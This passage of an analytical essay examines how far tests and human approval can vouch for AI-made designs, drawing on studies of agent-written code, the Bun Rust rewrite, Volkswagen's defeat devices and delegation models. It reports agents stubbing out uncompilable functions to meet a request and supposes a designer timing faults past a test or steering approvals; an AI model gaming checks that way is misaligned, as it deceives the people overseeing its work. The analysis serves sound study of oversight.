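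Reasonable choices of method can change this ratio a lot. Rahman and colleagues' earlier study of the same lines found a ratio of 0.83 when each pull request counted equally. When each line counted equally, the ratio was 0.91 and no longer statistically significant, because a few enormous pull requests, including a human one that added more than 34,000 lines, dominated the result. The share of human lines later modified rose from 30% to 50% when the count included third-party code copied into projects and files generated by tools, because projects replace such files all at once.

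The earlier study inferred the reason for each change by searching commit messages for keywords, so its classifications depended on small details of the search. If the search matched the letters "auth" anywhere in a message, it also matched "Co-authored-by", which agents add to their commits. That alone made agents' code appear to need much more preventive maintenance than human code.

Rahman and colleagues found that code from agents working under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code under nearly every method. The result for Devin, an agent that developers use to hand over whole tasks, depended on the method. When comparisons across projects treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code. But one edit often changes many lines of the same project, and when the analysis allowed for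 this, only 3 of the 22 found a difference. Randomly shuffling the labels produced as many. Comparisons within the same project found no difference.

The long life of code is also ambiguous evidence of its quality, because people leave code alone both when it works and when they don't understand it well enough to change it. Rahman and colleagues found that people make most of the changes to agents' code, so if that code is hard to maintain, people bear most of the burden. The pull requests in the study date from before August 2025, and the agents have changed since.

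### Asking new people to change the code

The most direct way to test maintainability is to have someone else change the code. Borg, Hewett and colleagues did this in *Echoes of AI* (2025), a controlled trial with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, new participants each extended a randomly assigned solution from the first phase, without any AI help.

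People who changed code that someone else had written with AI assistance were slightly faster on average, and the code scored slightly higher on an automated measure of quality. Neither difference was statistically significant overall, though the improvement in quality was significant when the first developer already used AI regularly. So the trial found no sign that AI assistance made code harder for other people to change, at least for a single feature in one application.

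Some automated comparisons also favour AI. Almukhtar and colleagues cite a study by Santa Molison and colleagues, which found that AI solutions to Python programming tasks can have fewer bug-type issues and take less estimated effort to fix than human solutions. On harder, competition-level tasks, the AI solutions sometimes had serious structural problems that were uncommon in human code.

Supervision might explain much of the disagreement between these studies. In *Echoes of AI*, a developer steered the assistant and could reject its suggestions, and Rahman and colleagues' most favourable result also concerned supervised agents, whereas the maintainers in the March 2026 study judged unsupervised first attempts. But part of the apparent gap between supervised and unsupervised agents may come from when projects merged their code. In Rahman and colleagues' earlier study, Devin's code merged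 on or after 16 May 2025 lasted longer than human code.

### A C compiler written by sixteen agents

The changes in these studies were mostly small enough for one person to read. In 2026, two much larger projects relied mainly on test suites. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. Its author, Carlini, works at Anthropic, which makes the model. The agents produced 100,000 lines of Rust code in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000.

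The compiler passed 99% of most standard compiler test suites, including a notoriously hard one from GCC, the established free compiler. It could also build a working Linux system for three processor families. To help the agents find their mistakes, Carlini wrote a test that compiled most of Linux with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the result failed to run, the fault had to be in the files the new compiler had compiled.

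Tests like these check whether a compiled program works, but not how fast it runs. Even with all its optimizations on, the new compiler produced less efficient programs than GCC with all optimizations off. Jones reports in *An LLM generated C compiler* that at least one of the optimizations did nothing in a few basic tests, although the compiler contains code that is supposed to perform it. A test that only compares a program's output can't detect this, because the output is the same with or without the optimization.

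The code also became hard to extend for the agents, who maintained it themselves. They often wrote new versions of functions that already existed elsewhere in the project, so Carlini assigned one agent to merge the duplicates and another to criticize the design and improve its structure. Near the end, new features frequently broke old ones. Carlini added stricter automatic testing of every change, but the problem persisted, and several limitations remained despite his efforts to fix them. He calls the code's quality reasonable, but nowhere near what an expert would write.

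The finished system also failed to meet Carlini's requirement that the compiler have no dependencies, because it relied on GCC. On one family of processors, Linux needs start-up code that fits into 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version took up more than 60, so the agents had the compiler call GCC for that step. The demonstration also used GCC's tools for the final stages of building a program, because the agents' own versions were still unreliable.

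Some experts were more impressed by the structure. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, wrote in a review that the project had preserved its architectural structure while coordinating several subsystems. skybrian quoted the review in *The Claude C Compiler* on a discussion forum.

### Moving Bun to another language

Bun is a popular tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. It was written in about 535,000 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Memory mistakes had caused many crashes and leaks, and Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated the whole program into Rust in 11 days, for about $165,000. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

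Bun's tests suit this kind of job because they don't depend on the language Bun is written in. On Linux, the suite contains more than 60,000 tests, which make about 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new version only after the whole suite had passed on every platform, with no tests skipped or deleted. Two AI reviewers also looked for faults in each change, and he read much of the code himself.

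At one stage, Sumner asked the agents to get every part of the program to compile. Some of them replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, which met the request but would have made the program useless. He noticed and tightened the reviewers' instructions. Later tests would also have caught most of the stand-ins.

After the merge, users and developers found 19 faults that the old version didn't have, and the Bun team fixed them all. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig runs the code inside a certain kind of check in every version of a program, while Rust's equivalent leaves it out of the version that ships to users. One such check contained a step that live updating needed for some web projects, so the feature worked for Bun's developers but failed for users with those projects. The agents also left in a placeholder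 value that cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects hit that limit.

The new version also fixed 128 known bugs. In one test that packaged the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Sumner argues that the code is as easy to maintain as before because he asked for a close translation, so anyone who understands the old version will understand the new one. This is plausible, but the judgement comes from the team that chose the rewrite, about two months after the merge. The close translation also gave the agents much less latitude than the ones that built the compiler, because the old code already determined most of the structure.

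Kelley (2026) is much less convinced in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*. He leads the Zig project, which had just lost a prominent user, so he isn't a neutral critic. But he points out that the same tests had missed the bugs that prompted the rewrite, so passing them is weak evidence that a million new lines are sound. Since the merge, the Bun team has added automated tests that feed the program's parsers huge numbers of unusual inputs, leading to around 15 further fixes.

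Kelley also notes that Sumner doesn't report how long the new version takes to compile. He says Zig's own compiler, which is about the same size as the old Bun, takes 16 seconds to build from scratch and 90 milliseconds to rebuild after each edit. Users don't notice compile time, but a slow build delays developers every time they change the code. Sumner divided the Rust code into about 100 parts to speed up compilation, but he doesn't say how well this worked.

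### Libraries, languages and versions that nobody specified

Most software also relies on libraries (ready-made code that other people maintain) and outside services. When a request doesn't name them, the designer chooses them, which is how Google's service came to dominate the speech recognition programs in *The Invisible Hand*. Programming languages show a similar pattern. Almukhtar and colleagues studied Python partly because earlier research had found that language models default to it, even when other languages may suit a task equally well.

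Newer evidence covers the library versions that agents choose. *AI builds, We Analyze* (Ghammam and Almukhtar, 2026) examined 387 pull requests in which AI agents changed build files, which tell a computer how to assemble a program and which libraries to include. Projects merged 61.4% of the pull requests. Of the 945 files, 824 had no detectable flaws before or after the change, 31 improved and 66 got worse. Like the refactoring study, this one had no human comparison group.

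The 66 files that got worse gained 364 flaws. The most common, with 97 cases, was a wildcard, an instruction to use whatever version of a library is available when the program is built. A program with a wildcard may pass its tests and later be rebuilt with different code, so what the approver accepted can change without a new request. The agents also added 60 deprecated libraries or features, which their makers advise users to stop relying on, and 27 outdated versions. Support for these runs out while the software stays the same. A functional test on the day of approval is unlikely to catch any of these problems.

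GitHub Copilot added 226 flaws across 266 files, while Codex added 53 across 326. The number of flaws in a project's build files may therefore depend on which agent its developers use. The agents also removed 54 flaws, including seven wildcards and six outdated versions, so they can clean up a project's dependencies too.

### When many systems share one choice

A repeated preference matters even if each choice is reasonable. Suppose 1,000 water companies each buy a pump controller that sends its log to a cloud service and, unlike in the original example, stops when that service fails. Ten services are equally good, and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. The companies might spread evenly over the ten services, or they might all use the same one because the same AI system designed their controllers.

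| | 100 controllers on each of ten services | All 1,000 on one service |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of controllers that stop per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that at least one controller stops in a year | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that more than half stop in the same year | about 1 in 5 billion | 1% |

Each company faces the same risk in both cases, so its own tests would give the same result, but the risk to the country is very different. If most pumps stop at once, there may not be enough engineers or spare parts, and neighbouring towns can't help one another. A weaker preference is enough to cause this. If 78% of the controllers used one service, as with the speech recognition programs, there would still be a 1% chance each year of losing 780 at once.

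Sharing also has advantages. Many users find faults sooner than a few would, and one repair can reach them all. If a popular service fails half as often as its rivals, choosing it halves the average number of failures, although they still happen all at once. Human developers also tend to follow the crowd, so AI systems aren't the only source of this problem. But a person can usually see what colleagues have chosen and choose differently, while a model that answers each request separately has no information about the other 999.

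Bun has over 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has used the Rust version since June 2026. Willison (2026), a programmer, found the new version in his own copy of Claude Code before Bun's team had made it a regular release, and concluded that it was already running on millions of devices. According to Sumner, the tool started about 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise hardly anyone noticed the switch. If one of the 19 faults had affected something that Claude Code relies on, a single update would have spread it to all those devices, and the repair would have reached them the same way.

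## What do accepted designs do outside the tested conditions and uses?

Bun's 60,000 tests missed faults that depended on conditions the suite left out, such as how some users had set up their web projects. No test suite covers every condition or use, so an accepted design may fail in ways nobody foresaw, or somebody may use it for a purpose its approver never considered. Physical engineering has a longer record of both than AI-written software, and one of the strangest cases is a circuit that a computer program designed in the 1990s.

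### A circuit that depended on its own patch of silicon

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) set a program to design a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The output had to stay at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 for the other. The circuit ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose connections and logic a computer can change by loading a string of bits. Thompson used 100 cells in one corner of the chip, which took 1,800 bits to set up.

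Each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of either tone lasts tens of thousands of times longer. The circuit had no clock and no outside parts to measure time with, and many people thought the task was impossible. The program worked by artificial evolution:

1. It generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits and loaded each onto the real chip in turn.
2. It fed each circuit ten half-second bursts in random order, five of each tone, while an instrument measured the average output voltage.
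3. It scored each circuit on the size of the difference between its average output for one tone and for the other.
4. It copied the best circuit unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 from the current ones, favouring high scorers, by mixing their strings and flipping a few bits.
5. It repeated this for 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 trials, over two to three weeks.

The best circuit in the first generation gave 5 volts whatever the tone. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Along the way, the circuit swapped which tone produced the high voltage. The score counted only the size of the difference between the two voltages, so it left open which tone would produce the high one, and nobody chose this.

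Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He first set aside every cell with no path of wires to the output, which left about half of them. A second program then held cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change only if the circuit still worked. The circuit turned out to need 32 cells, including a few with no path to the output. When Thompson held one of these constant, the circuit's performance collapsed. He suspected that they acted on their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. Later probing suggested that they slightly altered the delays of signals passing beside them, but nobody fully worked out how the circuit measured the length of a pulse.

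The circuit also depended on temperature. During the search the chip had stayed within 5 degrees of about 31 °C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output for one of the tones briefly flickered to the wrong voltage. When he loaded the circuit into a different area of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. It also performed worse on another chip of the same type.

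These losses were modest. Another circuit from the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new area, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance there. The original circuit also responded sensibly to tones that nobody had tested, giving a steady 5 volts for any tone above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 for any below 1.6 kHz.

Nobody intended the circuit to be fragile, and the program couldn't have favoured fragile circuits because it had no information about other chips or temperatures. Human engineers avoid dependence on a particular chip or temperature by splitting a circuit into parts, restricting how the parts interact and usually adding a clock, so that the circuit behaves the same on every chip of its type. Thompson left out these constraints so that the search could use all of the silicon's physical behaviour. To make the circuits less fragile, he proposed scoring each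 candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He wasn't certain this would work, because no set of trials can include every combination of conditions.

### Crash protection on the tested side

Car designers, unlike Thompson's program, know that people sit on both sides of a car. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, began crashing cars at 40 miles an hour into a barrier that hit only the outer 25% of the front on the driver's side. This barrier largely misses a car's main front structure. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles in response, and nearly three quarters of these then earned a good rating.

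IIHS then ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings (*Small overlap gap*, 2016). Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, did well enough for a good rating. Three would have rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4 than it had on the driver's side, and the door came open. In the Nissan Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and the door hinge pillar tore off. Mueller and Nolan's conference paper on these tests, *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (2016), attributes the lower ratings mainly to this greater intrusion.

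A visual inspection wouldn't have identified all the weak vehicles. The RAV4 and the Rogue were visibly different on the two sides, but the Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical, and the barrier still pushed much further into them on the passenger's side. The institute thought their makers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker metal on the driver's side only.

The manufacturers had deliberately strengthened one side, but there is no sign that they wanted passengers to be less protected or tried to hide the difference. The institute had encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if that meant improving more vehicles sooner. Unlike the driver's seat, the front passenger seat is often empty. Some of the difference also comes from the supports for the steering wheel and pedals, which every car needs and which brace the driver's side. The sample was small, with seven vehicles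 and mostly one crash on each side, and the institute noted that the differences for the Tucson and the Honda CR-V were small enough to be chance.

An older test strikes 40% of the car's front, and countries that drive on the left run it on the right-hand side. When the institute ran that test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, both did well. Manufacturers selling the same car around the world already had a reason to protect both sides in that kind of crash.

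The institute added a passenger-side version of the newer test in 2017. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), virtually every vehicle it tested was by then earning good ratings on both sides. The original test had also improved safety, as drivers of vehicles rated good were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor.

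But gaps kept appearing elsewhere. The older frontal test had a dummy only in the driver's seat. According to IIHS (2025), the institute added one behind the driver in 2022 to encourage similar progress in the back. It also replaced its side-impact test with one that delivers 82% more energy. In IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test*, only one of 20 small SUVs earned a good rating in the new test, although all 20 had good ratings in the old one.

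### Engines that recognized the test

Volkswagen did more than neglect untested conditions. Its diesel cars had software that detected the emissions test. According to the US Justice Department's January 2017 press release, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company's engineers began designing a diesel engine in 2006 for the American market, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form harmful ozone, were about to take effect. They concluded that they couldn't meet the limits and still build a car that enough people would buy, so they decided to cheat.

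In the official test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected this pattern and ran the emission controls fully. On the road, the software cut the controls back, and the car emitted up to 40 times the NOx limit. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States.

There is plenty of evidence of intent in the Volkswagen case. According to the charges, a manager authorized the project knowing that the cars could pass only with this software. When parts began to fail around 2012, engineers suspected that running in test mode was straining the exhaust system. They refined the software so that it also used the steering wheel's angle to recognize the test, and employees told regulators that the update was meant to improve durability. Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty, but the charges against individual employees were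 still unproven at that point.

Road measurements exposed the scheme in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT). Researchers drove three diesel cars on ordinary routes and measured their emissions with portable equipment. One car exceeded the NOx limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, although both passed the official cycle in the laboratory. The third met the limit everywhere except on rural hills, so a diesel car could meet the limit on most of the routes.

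Manufacturers of heavy truck engines went through a similar scandal in the 1990s, which Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash examined in *The Law of the Test*, a 2017 law review article. According to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015), the laboratory test measured engines at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the results. After some time on the open road, the engines' computers allegedly adjusted the fuel mix to make the engines more responsive. Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Scandal Harkens Back to Truck Engine Makers’ 1998 Battle With EPA* quotes an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) official who said that NOx emissions doubled or tripled once conditions no longer resembled the test.

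In *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, a short summary of their research, Coglianese and Nash put the excess at more than a million tons of NOx, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers settled with the agency in 1998 for $83 million.

Intent is harder to judge in the truck case. The manufacturers programmed the engines to run differently on the road, but according to Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'*, they denied polluting illegally and said the agency had known about the test. A company that believes passing the test is its whole obligation can therefore deliberately choose how an engine behaves outside the test without intending to deceive anyone. Volkswagen's employees wanted regulators to believe something false, but the evidence for that is mostly what people knew and told the regulators, so an engineer with only the two engines and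 their test results couldn't easily tell the cases apart.

Coglianese and Nash criticize performance-based regulation, in which the law sets the result and leaves the method to the company. Its main attraction is that it lets companies find cheaper ways to comply, but the same freedom lets them find cheaper ways to pass the test, so regulators have to keep looking for evasion. Current American rules for heavy-duty engines no longer rely on the official test alone. Under eCFR's *Prohibition of defeat devices*, the agency may test an engine in any conditions it could reasonably meet in normal use. If the agency investigates a design, the manufacturer must show that it doesn't weaken the emission controls outside the official procedure.

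### Tuned to the expected disturbances

Thompson's circuit and the one-sided SUVs both performed well under the tested conditions and worse outside them. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999), the physicist Jean Carlson and the control engineer John Doyle give a general account of this pattern. They argue that optimizing a system to withstand expected disturbances makes it efficient and robust against them, but extremely sensitive to unexpected disturbances and to flaws in its own design.

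Their main example is a forest on a grid. Sparks land more often in some places than in others, and each fire burns every tree connected to the one it starts in. The owner wants as many trees as possible to survive. If the owner plants at random, the forest can't be very dense, because beyond a certain density most trees connect and one spark can burn nearly everything. An owner who knows where sparks usually land can plant almost everywhere and leave thin firebreaks, close together where sparks are common and far apart where they are rare. This forest yields more timber, but a spark in an area where sparks are rare burns a large block of trees.

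A single row of trees shows the drawback. Suppose the row has 100 trees and four firebreaks, and a road runs past the first ten trees. Ninety percent of sparks land among those ten, and the rest are spread evenly over the other 90. Evenly spaced breaks make five blocks of 20 trees, so every fire burns 20. The best layout for the expected sparks has blocks of 5, 5, 30, 30 and 30 trees.

| Average number of trees a spark burns | Evenly spaced breaks | Breaks tuned to the road |
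|---|---|---|
| Most sparks near the first ten trees, as expected | 20 | 7.5 |
| Sparks equally likely everywhere | 20 | 27.5 |
| Most sparks near the last ten trees | 20 | 29.7 |

The tuned layout would easily beat the even one if the owner tested both with sparks from the road, but it would do about 50% worse than the even one if the road moved to the other end.

The only error in the forest example is the assumption about where sparks land. The owner's score is correct, since surviving trees are all that matter, whereas in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem the score omits something people care about. A customer who listed every property they valued could therefore still receive a fragile design if the tests covered too few conditions.

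A designer can partly avoid this kind of fragility. In *Optimal Design, Robustness, and Risk Aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) made the designer in this model averse to very large losses, and disastrous fires became much less likely. But such a designer still has to know roughly where the sparks land. In the row of trees, an owner who knew nothing about the sparks and wanted to limit the worst possible fire would space the breaks evenly, and would lose 20 trees instead of 7.5 for as long as the road stayed where it was.

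### How long it takes to rule out a rare failure

A customer could run the tests for longer to look for rare failures, but the length of the test limits how low a failure rate it can establish. If a design fails at random at a constant rate of λ times an hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, the customer needs a failure-free test long enough that a design failing at rate λ would have only a 5% chance of passing. That requires e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives T ≈ 3/λ.

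| Claim at 95% confidence | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 failure per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| Under 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| Under 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| Under 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The last row matters because aviation authorities use about one failure per billion flight hours as the standard for failures that could destroy an airliner. A single failure during the test would raise the required test time from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion.

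By this standard, the water company's test of 1,000 simulated hours establishes very little. At 95% confidence, it shows only that the controller fails less often than about once every two weeks. A controller that fails once in 100,000 hours on average has a 99% chance of passing. If 1,000 water companies each installed one, there would be about 88 failures a year.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined ways around this. One is to fix each fault as testing reveals it and extrapolate from the improving record, but they found that this also takes far too much testing to support a claim about extremely rare failures. Another is redundancy, where one program can take over from another. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, a rate that is feasible to test, both should fail in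 the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. But that figure is valid only if the programs fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can confirm independence at such low rates without the same impossible amount of testing. Experiments had already found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Two programs from one language model could be even more alike, given how consistently such models answer a vague request.

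Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion. Someone who knows only that a design has run for some number of hours without failing should give it roughly an even chance of running for the same number again without failing. After the water company's test, that means roughly even odds of getting through another six weeks. Anyone much more confident must be relying on something besides the test, such as long experience with similar designs.

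Experience with an old design carries over only to new designs that resemble it. If a controller has millions of hours in service, some of that record applies to a successor that copies most of it. Almost none applies to an unfamiliar design found by a strong AI optimizer, even if that design scores better on every test.

Simulation is faster than real time, but a simulator can reproduce only the failures that its developers built into it. Running many copies at once helps only if failures don't depend on age. A common kind of firmware clock counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number, which runs out after 1,193 hours. If controller B stopped the pump at that point, 1,000 copies could each run for 1,000 hours, a total of one million hours without a failure, and then all stop eight days later. A designer could also deliberately time a fault to appear just after the test ends.

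### Code that works until somebody attacks it

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use, but an attacker looks for an input that ordinary use would never produce. A program that mishandles one input in a trillion will pass almost any random test, but an attacker who works out which input it is can send it whenever they like.

Researchers have begun to test whether the same AI-written program both works and resists attack. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had language models write backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. The 392 tasks combine 28 kinds of application with 14 programming frameworks. The researchers checked each program's behaviour with functional tests, then ran real attacks on it. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o1, got 62% of the programs to work. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's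 working programs.

A program that survives these attacks may still have weaknesses that the researchers didn't test for, so even fewer programs may be secure. When reminded about security, the models wrote more programs that resisted attack, but some models then wrote fewer working programs.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark closer to everyday development. It consists of 200 feature requests from real open-source projects, each of which a human programmer had once answered with code that contained a security flaw. A coding agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of the requests, but working code that was also secure for only 10.5%, or about one in six of the working solutions. Adding hints to the request about the likely vulnerability didn't solve the problem.

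Zhao and colleagues chose tasks on which people had already failed, so these numbers don't show that AI systems write less secure code than people, and they probably overstate how often the agent's ordinary work is insecure. Newer models have since replaced the ones both benchmarks tested. But a project that relied only on functional tests would have accepted the insecure solutions along with the secure ones.

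### Fitness for a harmful purpose

A design can also work exactly as its approver expected and still suit a harmful purpose. People call such a design dual-use. Controller B's open remote interface is a small example, because an intruder could use it to attack the rest of the water company's network.

Controller B's fitness for misuse doesn't affect its test results, because a test of the intended function only checks what the design does when somebody uses it as intended. The pressure test would give the same result if the interface accepted only the few commands that the pump needs.

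Controller B would run the pump just as well without this extra, but in other cases the harmful ability is part of the useful one. Drug designers want software that can predict which compounds are toxic so that they can avoid them, but the better it predicts toxicity, the more it could help somebody who wants toxic compounds. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) reported in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* that when they redirected one company's drug-design software, it proposed thousands of compounds with high predicted toxicity within hours. They made none of the compounds and the toxicity figures were only predictions, so the study shows how easily somebody could redirect the software, but not how hard it would be to make a weapon. Still, a customer who tested the software on its intended job would have seen only that it was good at avoiding toxicity.

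Some reviews of biological design tools, AI models that propose proteins or genetic sequences, now assess potential for misuse separately from performance. The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*, published in 2025 by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, covers 57 such tools and considers how much each could help with misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could obtain it. It places 13 in its highest category of concern, and most of those were fully open for anyone to download.

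Some developers run their own checks. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2, a model of DNA, on genomes from across the living world, but left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. They then checked that the finished model performed poorly on those viruses, as intended. The check applies only to the released version, which anyone with a copy can train further.

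## How far can a designer steer the result if a human must approve every design?

A veto limits what a designer can get approved, but the designer still chooses which designs to submit. Regulators approved Volkswagen's diesels, and the water company would have accepted controller B, though both could have refused. Economists have studied this arrangement since the 1970s, mostly among officials and managers, and have used models to quantify how much each side controls.

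### One side proposes, the other accepts or refuses

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled local referendums on public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and the voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law sets in advance, such as last year's budget or zero. Romer and Rosenthal call the official the agenda setter and assume that this person wants the largest budget that will pass. A superintendent may want this out of a sincere belief that the schools deserve more.

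Suppose the water company is the only approver and is choosing how much remote access its new controller should allow, on a scale where its ideal is 50. Its present controller, the status quo, allows 20. The company cares only about the distance from 50, so it will accept anything from 20 to 80, because nothing in that range is further from 50 than the status quo. A designer who wants as much remote access as possible proposes 80 and gets it.

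| Status quo | Highest proposal the company accepts | Distance from the company's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 80 | 30 |
| 45 | 55 | 5 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |

A veto limits the designer less when the alternative to approving the design is worse. In every row, the accepted proposal is exactly as far from 50 as the status quo, so the company gains nothing from the new controller and the designer gets the whole benefit of the change.

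Romer and Rosenthal describe a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis suggests that if a new bridge is worth building, its best size doesn't depend on the state of the old one. But in their model, the worse the old bridge is, the more money the department can get approved. If the old bridge is bad enough, every voter would prefer a cheaper replacement to the one that passes.

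They also find, in what they call a seemingly perverse result, that voters can be better off if the official may spend some money without asking them. An official who could spend 45 without a vote could get voters to approve at most 55, while one who could spend only 20 without a vote could get them to approve 80.

### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon offered a good test of the model because each school district's fallback budget depended on a figure from 1916 that grew by 6% a year. The fallback therefore varied widely between districts for reasons that had little to do with their schools' current needs.

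Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed budget votes in 111 Oregon school districts for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated that schools could not stay open if the fallback budget, which applied when voters rejected a proposal, was below about 211 dollars per student. Closure was a real threat, since some districts that failed to pass a budget had closed their schools for several months. Districts with fallbacks just below the threshold proposed budgets about 14% higher than districts just above it, after allowing for differences in income, tax cost and family size. However, the threshold was estimated from the same spending figures as the 14% gap, and the districts may have differed in ways the model missed.

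A later change in the law provides stronger evidence. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" set every district's fallback at no less than the previous year's spending. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

Ladha and colleagues also found that officials benefited because voters overlooked state aid, which averaged 229 dollars per student, about a quarter of the average proposed budget. Voters approved local taxes as if this money didn't exist, so each dollar of aid added a dollar to spending instead of reducing local taxes. This raised proposed budgets by about 30%, roughly twice the effect of the threat. Ignoring the aid also made the fallback look worse than it was, which strengthened the threat in many districts.

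State aid resembles an unmeasured property of a design, because the voters' veto limited local taxes, which they could see, but hardly affected the part of the budget they overlooked.

### Leaving the choice to somebody who knows more

An approver could avoid all this by specifying everything in advance, but the designer often knows more about what would work. Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in 1977. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) studies a version in which a principal commits to a set of permitted decisions, and a better-informed but biased agent picks the one it likes best. Acceptance criteria work in much the same way, with the approver as the principal and the designer as the agent.

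Suppose each site needs a certain size of motor, measured from 0 to 1, and every size is equally likely to be the right one. The designer knows the right size and the company doesn't. The designer always prefers a motor 0.1 larger than the right one, and the company's loss is the square of the error. The company has three main options:

1. It can give the designer full freedom. Every motor is 0.1 too large, so the average loss is 0.1² = 0.0100.
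2. It can cap the size at 0.9. Sites that need up to 0.8 still get a motor that is 0.1 too large. The remaining fifth of sites all get 0.9, which is at most 0.1 too large or too small. The average loss is about 0.0087.
3. It can fix the size at 0.5 for every site. The designer's bias no longer matters, but neither does its knowledge, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.0833.

So the company loses over eight times as much by removing the designer's latitude as by leaving all of it in place. The best cap equals the average right size of the sites it affects. Here that cap is 0.9, because it affects the sites that need between 0.8 and 1. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the general form of this condition, which shows how the best cap tightens as the bias grows.

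| Designer's bias | Loss with full freedom | Best cap | Loss with best cap | Loss with a fixed size of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.0833 |
| 0.2 | 0.0400 | 0.8 | 0.0293 | 0.0833 |
| 0.3 | 0.0900 | 0.7 | 0.0540 | 0.0833 |
| 0.4 | 0.1600 | 0.6 | 0.0747 | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

With a bias of 0.3, giving the designer full freedom is worse for the company than fixing the size, but capping the size is better than either. At 0.5, the company no longer benefits from the designer's knowledge.

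These figures assume the principal knows that every size is equally likely. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a principal who doesn't know which cases are common and judges each rule by its worst case. The loss from a fixed size of 0.5 can then reach 0.25, at a site that needs 0 or 1, while the loss from full freedom never exceeds the square of the bias. Full freedom is therefore better than a fixed size for any bias below 0.5, and no cap improves the worst case under full freedom.

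He and colleagues show that randomizing the permitted set improves the worst case. Their best rule always permits a default decision, never permits the decisions just above it, and beyond this gap lets the agent choose within a range whose limits are random. In one of their examples, a dean lets a department make a standard salary offer, or a much higher one to an exceptional candidate. The gap stops the department from adding a little to every offer. This rule cuts the worst-case loss from 0.25 to 0.17 when the bias is 0.5, but by only about 0.01% when the bias is 0.1, so a company with a slightly biased designer could ignore the rule.

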